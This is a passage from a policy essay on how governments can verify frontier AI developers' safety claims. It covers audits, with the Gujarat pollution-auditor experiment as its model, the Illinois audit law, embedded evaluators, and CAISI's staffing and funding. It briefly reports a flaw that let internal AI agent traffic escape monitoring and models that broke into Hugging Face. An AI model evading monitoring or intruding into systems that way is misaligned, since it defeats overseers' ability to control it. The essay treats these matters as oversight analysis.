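A buyer also knows what it ordered. An assessor can check for the 110 security requirements, whereas AI developers mostly write their own thresholds. And a buyer usually suffers from its own mistakes, as the Coast Guard did when it lost eight boats. If a review body accepts a weak assessment of a model's hacking ability, most of the people harmed will have had no part in the decision, so the body may feel less pressure to improve.

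Even a buyer with money to withhold can back down from requiring outside checks. The Pentagon spent six years preparing to require them, then stopped, partly because it feared that small suppliers would leave. It would have even less leverage over a company that makes one of the few leading AI models.

A government that buys AI models could still use its position as a customer. When the Pentagon buys access to a model, for example, it can require the developer to hand over its evaluation logs and allow tests as conditions of payment. A knowingly false statement in that paperwork could bring false-claims liability, and employees would have a financial reason to report it. The model the Pentagon buys is often built on the same one the public uses, so the public would also get some of the benefit. But these terms would bind only companies that want the contract, and a developer with enough private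 customers could turn it down.

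## What makes an outside auditor's report trustworthy?

Review bodies could leave much of the checking to outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour this partly to avoid relying entirely on governments' technical skill and speed. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and a government that can't judge a developer's report may not be able to judge the auditor's either. The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in western India.

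### An experiment with polluting factories

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has used private auditors to help control industrial pollution. The state's High Court introduced them because government inspections were not working. Each factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution board.

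On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed members with specified science and engineering degrees, and the board recertified the teams every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close factories that filed no report.

In practice, everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably making up readings. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review.

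Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and worked with the board to change the arrangement there. The other factories continued as before.

| | Normal arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The factory paid, about $480 on average | A central fund paid a fixed fee of about $900 |
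| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors, $800 for the next quarter and $1,050 for the most accurate half |

To find out how honest the normal reports were, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of the other factories. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that held only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

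The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors still adjusted their figures, since 39% of their soot readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the readings taken by the colleges. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

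The factories also cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the board's harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to honest reports only when they expected the regulator to act on them. An honest audit of an AI model might similarly change little if it went to CAISI, which can't order a developer to do anything.

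Because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed, but there are some clues. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at the factories under the new arrangement and not at the others. There is also tentative evidence that auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at ordinary factories too. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings in work if the factory chooses its auditor.

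The experiment lasted two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. About 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, and the new arrangement didn't significantly change that. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300.

In 2015 Gujarat extended part of the package statewide. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new rules require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. Software makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the officials can influence them.

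The most important limit on applying these results to AI is that the auditors measured well-defined quantities, so a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar answer. Nobody can measure in the same way whether the remaining risk from an AI model is acceptable.

### Factory inspectors and accountants

Many Western brands pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

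*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, illegally low wages and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 violations per visit. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, which controls for permanent differences between factories.

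| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A member of the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| A member of the team had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
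| The visit was unannounced | No significant difference |

Nobody repeated these audits, so a longer list of violations might include some that weren't there. Teams also differed in ways the researchers could not control. But the pattern is plausible, because each result fits a reason auditors might miss or overlook problems. For example, an auditor who returns to the same factory tends to look in the same places and may have become friendly with the managers.

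Who paid the auditor made a much smaller difference here than the whole package of changes did in Gujarat, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who paid, so a factory usually couldn't choose a lenient auditor even when it was paying. If so, who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays, although neither study separates the two effects.

Accounting offers a test of public inspection on its own, because companies on American stock exchanges still choose and pay their auditors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has decided who may audit these companies, inspected the auditors' work and fined audit firms for failures. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress left that out of the act.

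Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect with those it could not because some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. It does suggest that a government can improve audits by checking the auditors, even if the audited companies still hire them.

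Auditors in these three fields seem to report more problems when someone else may repeat their work and when the company can't reward them for a mild report. Training in the job also helps. Degrees and certificates are poorer predictors of good auditing. Gujarat's auditors had both, and nearly a third of their readings falsely showed compliance.

### Which laws require an outside audit?

No American law yet requires AI developers to have their safety practices audited. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws do not require audits. Illinois will be the first state to require them, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

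Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. The law uses the same thresholds as California's. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators delayed the start by a year. They also clarified the auditors' qualifications and what the audit should cover after Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others raised concerns.

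Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's law requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of advanced models. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for doing so again. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the law sets specific tests of the auditor's independence, including a financial one.

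The audit measures compliance with the law, which requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, that framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. An auditor could find that a company followed its framework perfectly even though the framework's thresholds were far too high.

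The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. Lawyers give different accounts of what the state receives. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the full report goes to the emergency agency and the attorney general, while Levi and colleagues say the developer sends them the redacted copy. Officials who saw only the redacted copy would have trouble telling whether the auditor had done a good job.

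Developers also have legal reasons to prefer a mild report. Cooley warns its clients that audits could become "roadmaps for regulators" and provide evidence for lawsuits, and advises them to consider how legal privilege applies. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. This would help a company fix faults early, but it could also show the company which audit firm is most lenient before it has to choose one.

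In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, though each company normally picks its own evaluators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, but these cover the risks of the platforms. According to Cooley, a law in Vietnam requires audits and independent tests of high-risk AI systems before they go into use and after significant changes. That law classifies particular systems by risk and does not examine how a frontier developer is run.

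The White House Accord gives outside auditors a role but leaves open who picks them, who pays them and who sees their reports. Each of these choices affected the results in Gujarat or in the factory audits, so the value of the Accord's audits will depend mostly on how those choices are made.

### How deep should an AI audit go?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can have in an audit. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. This is the best the industry does now, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for every company whose models are within about a year of the leaders. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and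 examine the company as a whole.

At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither this level nor the one below it is feasible yet. A regulator could still use the scale now by requiring every audit report to state its level, because audits at the two lowest levels can reach the same reassuring conclusion.

Auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, training records, compute allocation, board papers and staff to reach the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, instead of only confirming results the company selected.

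The paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends a waiting period for staff who move between developers and auditors. It leaves open the question of who should pay for audits, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI models, which could gain from a larger market for audits. But the advice on independence is more credible because it would restrict those organisations.

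#### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues argue for more access through embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. In their view, some risks depend on how a company uses its own models, which a tester who only sends questions to a model from outside can't see.

A METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March found that changing a single software setting caused the company's system to misclassify traffic from its internal AI agents, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor that traffic. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

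In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models that broke into Hugging Face. They noticed limitations in the transcripts they received and asked for a fuller set. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

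The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have since committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. Amodei's commitment is to an ongoing arrangement. Both commitments are voluntary, so either company could later narrow or end the access.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether a removal affected the conclusions. Serious problems that nobody fixed would go to the board, and in the worst cases to a government body.

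A contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would be bad for the public. If companies withdrew after unfavourable assessments, the published assessments would look better than the full set, as happened with antidepressant trials. If a contract contains such a clause, the developer should at least have to announce each time it uses it.

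#### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Competition would encourage them to find better and cheaper methods, which governments are slow to develop.

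Licensed regulators could compete by being lenient, so the government would have to measure their results and withdraw licences from those that do badly. That works for harms that happen often enough to count, but if a catastrophe has never happened, a strict regulator and a careless one might both have perfect records for years.

The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would also use licensed verification organisations. Licensing can keep out unqualified firms and lets the government revoke a firm's licence. But Gujarat already certified its auditors and could decertify them, and a factory could still buy a false report for a few hundred dollars.

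### How the schemes compare with Gujarat

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work | Does accuracy affect pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, normal arrangement | Factory | Factory | Hardly anyone | No |
| Gujarat, new arrangement | Random draw | Central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Yes, in the second year |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Nobody routinely | No |
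| Embedded assessments so far | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Nobody routinely | No |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Standard terms would limit shopping for auditors | Undecided | A new oversight body | No |
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government, by measuring results | Only through the loss of a licence |

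The Illinois scheme resembles Gujarat's original one, with qualified auditors, independence rules and penalties for companies that fail to file. It will have none of the four features that the researchers added in Gujarat, and neither Levi and colleagues nor Cooley mentions any plan for the state to repeat part of an auditor's work.

Auditing AI developers might still work better than that scheme did. The public will see at least part of every report, and an audit firm with a few famous clients has more to lose from a scandal than one of the dozens of small audit firms in Ahmedabad did. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation matters more when there are few auditors, but add that recent American history shows even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without a regulator.

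Illinois could add some of the missing features by amending its law, which already lets the emergency agency charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering it. The amendment could add the cost of the audits to those fees and let the agency assign the auditors. Developers would still pay for the audits, but no auditor would depend on a particular company for its next contract.

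The independent experts who test models for the EU already have one of the features, since the Commission appoints them.

Assigning a new auditor to an AI developer every year would waste time, because learning how the developer's systems work takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. The factory audits suggest that auditors shouldn't stay too long either, since returning auditors found fewer problems. A reasonable compromise might be a three-year assignment with a few team members replaced each year.

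### Can a second team repeat an AI audit?

Random checks worked in Gujarat because the colleges doing them could repeat the auditor's measurements. Many statements in an AI audit can be checked in a similar way.

| Auditor's statement | How a government team could check it |
|---|---|
| "The tested model is the released model." | Compare the identifiers in the logs with the public version |
| "The developer disclosed every evaluation it ran." | Pick some computing jobs at random and look for their results in the report |
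| "We found no serious incidents in the logs." | Read a random sample of the same logs |
| "The safeguards resisted our attacks." | Attack them with a different team |
| "The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions by AI agents." | Run it on a fresh set of examples |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable." | No measurement settles this; other experts can only review the argument |

The government's team wouldn't need to check everything. Suppose a report contains 100 checkable statements, five of them false, and the team checks 20 at random. It has a 68% chance of finding at least one false statement, or 90% if ten are false. An auditor that expects to lose its licence for a false statement would not want to take that risk. These odds assume that the team recognises any false statement it checks.

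Some honest auditors will miss problems, and a government could measure this too. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For an AI audit, the government and a few of the developer's staff could hide realistic fake incidents in the logs, or switch off one of the monitors on a test system. The share of these planted problems that the auditor finds would give the government a rare quantitative measure of the auditor's competence.

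These results could also set a bonus for accuracy. A bonus for the number of problems found would produce long lists of trivial ones. Gujarat's formula avoided this by comparing the auditor's readings with the colleges', so an auditor who exaggerated pollution also lost money.

The last statement in the table is the most important and the hardest to check. Auditors can make it easier to judge by separating their measurements from their conclusions. A reader could then accept the measurements but disagree that the risk was acceptable.

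### Are there enough independent auditors?

Few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators will have to move staff from tests and research to embedded assessments. The Pentagon's certification scheme also struggled to find assessors, but it had about 80,000 contractors to cover, while the Illinois law covers only a handful of developers, according to National Law Review.

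If six developers are each audited once a year, and each audit takes ten people three months, the total is 180 person-months, or 15 full-time staff. These numbers are guesses, and real audits could easily take three times as long, but even 45 people is a small profession. A legal requirement for audits should help it grow, because a firm can hire and train people more confidently if it knows that developers will have to buy audits in 2028.

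Finding independent auditors will be harder than finding enough auditors. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Irregular has built or run tests for both. If five organisations can do an audit and three have recently worked for the developer, only two are left for a random draw. A strict rule against past contracts could exclude the people who know the most. The government may have to accept some auditors with past contracts, publish those contracts, and check these auditors' work more often.

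Many people qualified to audit AI developers have worked for them or would like to. In American finance, senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined, and senior auditors must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. A similar waiting period for AI auditors would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make the job less attractive to people whom developers can pay far more, so auditors would probably need higher salaries. A developer's former employees can be useful on an audit team because they know where to look, as long as someone else signs the findings.

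### Can auditors keep secrets?

Developers worry that auditors will leak valuable methods or expose weaknesses to attackers. Other industries have dealt with this for decades. Charnock and colleagues describe how European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank they examine and can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on its own secured computers, without taking copies, and a log records each inspection.

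Auditing on the developer's premises can be safer than testing from outside, because the developer doesn't have to send passwords or sensitive data over the internet. Evaluators may still overhear things unrelated to the audit, but companies can reduce this risk by seating them away from teams whose work isn't being audited.

Secrecy is a better reason to limit what the public sees than to limit what the auditor or the government sees. A report that explains how to get past a safeguard should not be published, but a review body can't judge the auditor's work without those details. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A government that relies on audits should insist on the full report every time.

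Companies might share less with an auditor if a court could later order the auditor to hand over its files. One court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Legislators could protect an auditor's working papers from private lawsuits while still giving the regulator access to them.

### What the government still has to do

Outside audits reduce the testing a government must do itself, but someone in government still has to judge the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would give most of this work to a non-profit "auditor of auditors" similar to the American accounting board. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A separate body might be able to pay better salaries than a ministry and change its methods faster. It would still need people who could tell when an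 auditor had missed something, and officials would have to know enough to approve sensible standards.

Repeating part of each audit could take few people. If an audit takes 30 person-months and a second team repeats a fifth of the work, that comes to six person-months per developer, so three full-time staff could cover six developers in a year. Even CAISI could spare that many. But they would have to be at least as good as the auditors, and they would need the right to enter a developer's offices or see its logs, which CAISI and UK AISI have only when a company agrees. An emergency-management agency such as the one in Illinois probably doesn't employ anyone who could do this work.

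A body reviewing AI audits would also need the result of every check, not only an overall figure. After the first year in Gujarat, the pollution board received only summary figures on the auditors' accuracy, which did not give it enough information to penalise particular factories. With the same kind of summary, the review body would know that some of the AI audit reports were wrong, but not which ones.

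## How could governments build the expertise themselves?

A government needs employees who know about as much as the developers or auditors they check. Most current proposals for getting such employees concern the US. CAISI (now CAISSI) has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration.

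### Pay and hiring

UK AISI made hiring from leading AI companies a performance target from the start. Petropoulos and Reddel report in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that within three months of its founding, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at such companies. Its freedom to pay above the civil service scale helped. In autumn 2025, the EU's AI Office had still not filled two senior posts that were vacant after its first 100 days.

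In the US, an ordinary federal employee could earn at most $195,200 in salary in 2025, or $250,600 including bonuses. An agency can offer a bonus of 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy. At the top salary, a 25% bonus brings the total to $244,000, so OPM approval can add only $6,600. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Recruits must also sell most of their shares in technology companies, which may cost some of them more than the pay cut.

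Slow hiring is a smaller obstacle than it was, because the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lets agencies skip most of the usual hiring steps for AI specialists until 2028. OPM can also approve "critical position pay" above the normal maximum.

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill to put CAISI into law, would let the centre pay up to 15 experts outside the normal rules, with salaries capped at the vice president's, which is below $300,000. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit of 15, then withdrew the proposal because the right number wasn't yet clear. Fifteen people would be at least half of CAISI's present staff, but 6% of the staff at a centre the size of UK AISI.

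OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technical staff into agencies for one or two years, in groups of 1,000. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, but the programme had brought in only ten by early June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to spend $50 million on a third of the fellows' salaries. But a shortage of candidates doesn't explain the slow start, so the money might not speed up hiring much. Fellows who stay for two years would also leave about when they had learned the work.

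The institute also proposes a reserve of people who keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. This avoids the pay problem but creates a worse conflict of interest. An engineer from Google could spend the spring reading OpenAI's evaluation logs and go back to Google in the summer. Reservists could safely build tests or train permanent staff if they never saw any developer's report. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would combine wider hiring powers with audits of temporary fellows.

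Permanent staff bring the same conflicts of interest as outside auditors. A review body could bar recruits from reviewing a former employer's models for a year or two, but in a team of 25, that rule might exclude the only person who understands a particular test.

### Money for CAISI

Congress funds agencies in two steps. One law authorises a maximum sum, and a separate appropriations law supplies the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's regular funding. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, a House rule bars such bills from exceeding a limit set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for CAISI. Obernolte's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included $100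 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The administration requested $28 million for CAISI for 2027, up from $11 million and above the $20 million ceiling, according to two officials at NIST, CAISI's parent institute (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 funding bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began, and a centre can't easily offer jobs before it knows its budget.

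The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. For $26 million a year, a "limited" version could run basic tests for the main risks and set baseline standards. For $84 million, an "equipped" version could run a much fuller set of tests more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 with benefits and overheads, or about $454,000 once contractors, computing and other costs are included. At that rate, CAISI's current $15 million would pay for 33 people, which is close to its actual size.

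IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the engineers who built it could move on to other work. This looks optimistic, because ExploitBench could separate the leading models at first, but within three months a model got a perfect score. If other tests become outdated as quickly, the $24.6 million that IFP sets aside for developing tests and standards would be a permanent cost, and probably too small.

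The most ambitious plan is the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes an enlarged centre called "CAISI+". It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year to run. Much of its distinctive value would come from a secure computing facility with no internet connection. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and a government that holds those weights becomes a target for foreign spies. The cluster could be small, at 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the security would take time to build. Without the facility, CAISI would have to run such tests on the developer's machines, where the developer might be able to watch. CAISI can ask a developer to turn off its logging during a test but, unlike the European Commission, cannot order it to.

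The memo's target was full capacity by early 2027, which would have required work to begin in 2025. Construction was due to start 12 to 18 months into the plan.

CAISI could get some money without a new law. IFP suggests moving funds within NIST or drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Raising CAISI's budget from the requested $28 million to $84 million would mean moving about 8% of NIST's proposed laboratory budget, on top of the cut. Other agencies could also pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff, though IFP thinks such stopgaps wouldn't sustain even the limited version.

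#### Charging developers

If AI developers paid $4 million per model, as drug companies do for a review, testing 20 models a year would raise $80 million, almost as much as IFP's equipped CAISI would cost. But testing in the US and Britain is voluntary, and a charge for each test would give developers a reason to decline it. A yearly levy on every large developer, tested or not, would avoid this problem but require legislation. The AI Security and Innovation Act contains no such levy.

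The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for charging companies for their own supervision. The largest online platforms pay the Commission a supervisory fee of at most 0.05% of their worldwide net income. An AI developer that made a loss would pay nothing under that formula, so a levy on revenue or computing power would work better for AI.

Another bill pending in Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. Donations are a poor substitute for a levy, because a company can stop donating after an unfavorable report.

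### A legal mandate and a different home

The executive branch created CAISI, so a president could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into law, give its director a place in any White House process on AI policy, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That access could matter, because good findings have not always reached decision-makers. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

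CAISI would still have several weaknesses under the bill. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill wouldn't protect the director from being dismissed as Collin Burns was after four days in the job. CAISI could publish its evaluations but wouldn't have to. It would gain no regulatory powers, and its mandate would expire after five years.

Information that developers give CAISI would also stay confidential unless they agreed to release it, and no government in the United States could use it to regulate them. This would make developers more willing to share. But if CAISI's staff found evidence in a developer's files that the company had made a false statement about safety, they probably couldn't pass it to California's attorney general.

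Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of Commerce. They argue that a department whose purpose is economic growth may put sales ahead of safety. The Energy Department has expertise in national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the State and War departments have expertise in diplomacy and weapons. But these departments have similar conflicts of interest. The Energy Department is building an AI data centre with Nvidia and Oracle, and the War Department buys AI models.

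The security agencies would offer clearances and classified computing. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA) already decides which models count as "covered". The NSA would probably keep its findings secret, whereas CAISI used to publish some of its findings. Any move could also cause staff to leave, as happened when the savings-bank supervisors moved to Dallas in 1983.

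The draft Great American AI Act would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow the Secretary only to study such a change.

In October 2026, Trump announced a White House coordinating body called the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, heads the Office of Personnel Management and could approve higher pay for technical staff. But Trump gave the force the job of keeping America ahead in AI, which makes it poorly suited to judge a report that might delay an American model.

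### Would larger testing bodies slow down releases?

An early version of the June order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump postponed signing it after companies complained of overregulation, and the final order gives the government 30 days and rules out licensing. In January, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported putting CAISI into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Republicans in Congress objected to the Great American AI Act, saying regulation could undermine innovation.

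It is reasonable to worry that a body with 200 testers will find more reasons to ask for another week of testing than a body with 25. Each extra week delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. A voluntary testing centre could also grow into a licensing office that Congress never voted for.

The US government held up American models in 2026 even though its testing centre, CAISI, was tiny. It put export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, with CAISI only marginally involved in either decision. Officials without good evidence can still block a model, and they may block the wrong one. When a review is fixed at 30 days, extra staff can run more tests without lengthening it.

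MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA new models for a 30-day review, which could be extended once by 30 days. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could release the model anyway if the NSA missed its deadline. An understaffed NSA would therefore delay every release by up to two months and still have no control over the release of models it couldn't assess in time.

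The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to grow for a different reason. Some federal agencies are delaying their use of AI agents because they have no clear security guidance, so a better-funded CAISI could speed up adoption. The institute proposes a budget of $50–100 million a year. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, *City Journal*, also calls for more capacity. The American right therefore disagrees more about whether testing should be compulsory than about whether the government should be good at it.

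### The bills in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, split the Great American AI Act into 11 bills because the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight committees. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor and that Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

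| Bill | What it would do for review capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year and a legal mandate for CAISI | The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for CAISI, and higher pay for experts | A draft, now in separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Outside reviews of developers | With the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
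| Future of AI Innovation Act | A legal mandate for CAISI and wider hiring powers | Senators introduced it in February |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA reviews | With two House committees since November |

*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November, says House Republicans want to pass the package before Democrats take control on 3 January. The main obstacle is that the package would override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws, but had not published the text.

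Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they have little reason to accept a compromise in December that they could improve in January. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

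### Sharing the work

CAISI and UK AISI already have an agreement to share research and testing. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries such as China. The institutes would save the most work by dividing the most labour-intensive tests. CAISI, which can work with the American nuclear laboratories, might question a model about nuclear weapons while UK AISI attacked its safeguards. If both ran every test, they would double the labour and learn little more, especially if they used the same questions.

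Developers may resist wider sharing of results, particularly with the European Commission, which can fine them. A company that voluntarily gives UK AISI a model could stop if the results reached the Commission. The American bill's ban on regulatory use names federal, state, local and tribal governments but not foreign ones, so a developer would probably want a separate promise. Politics could also limit sharing, because the America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to use its standards work against the EU's AI Act.

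Appointing experts for a single case can be faster than hiring permanent staff. The Commission can appoint them to test a model, and American agencies can borrow people from universities and non-profit organisations and split the cost with their employers. Ten specialists could run one of the four heavy tests in a month, by Stein and colleagues' lowest estimate. The government would have to check them for conflicts of interest and clear them to see secret material beforehand, because this could easily take longer than the review. When the case ends, the government loses much of what they learned.

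### Using AI systems to read reports and logs

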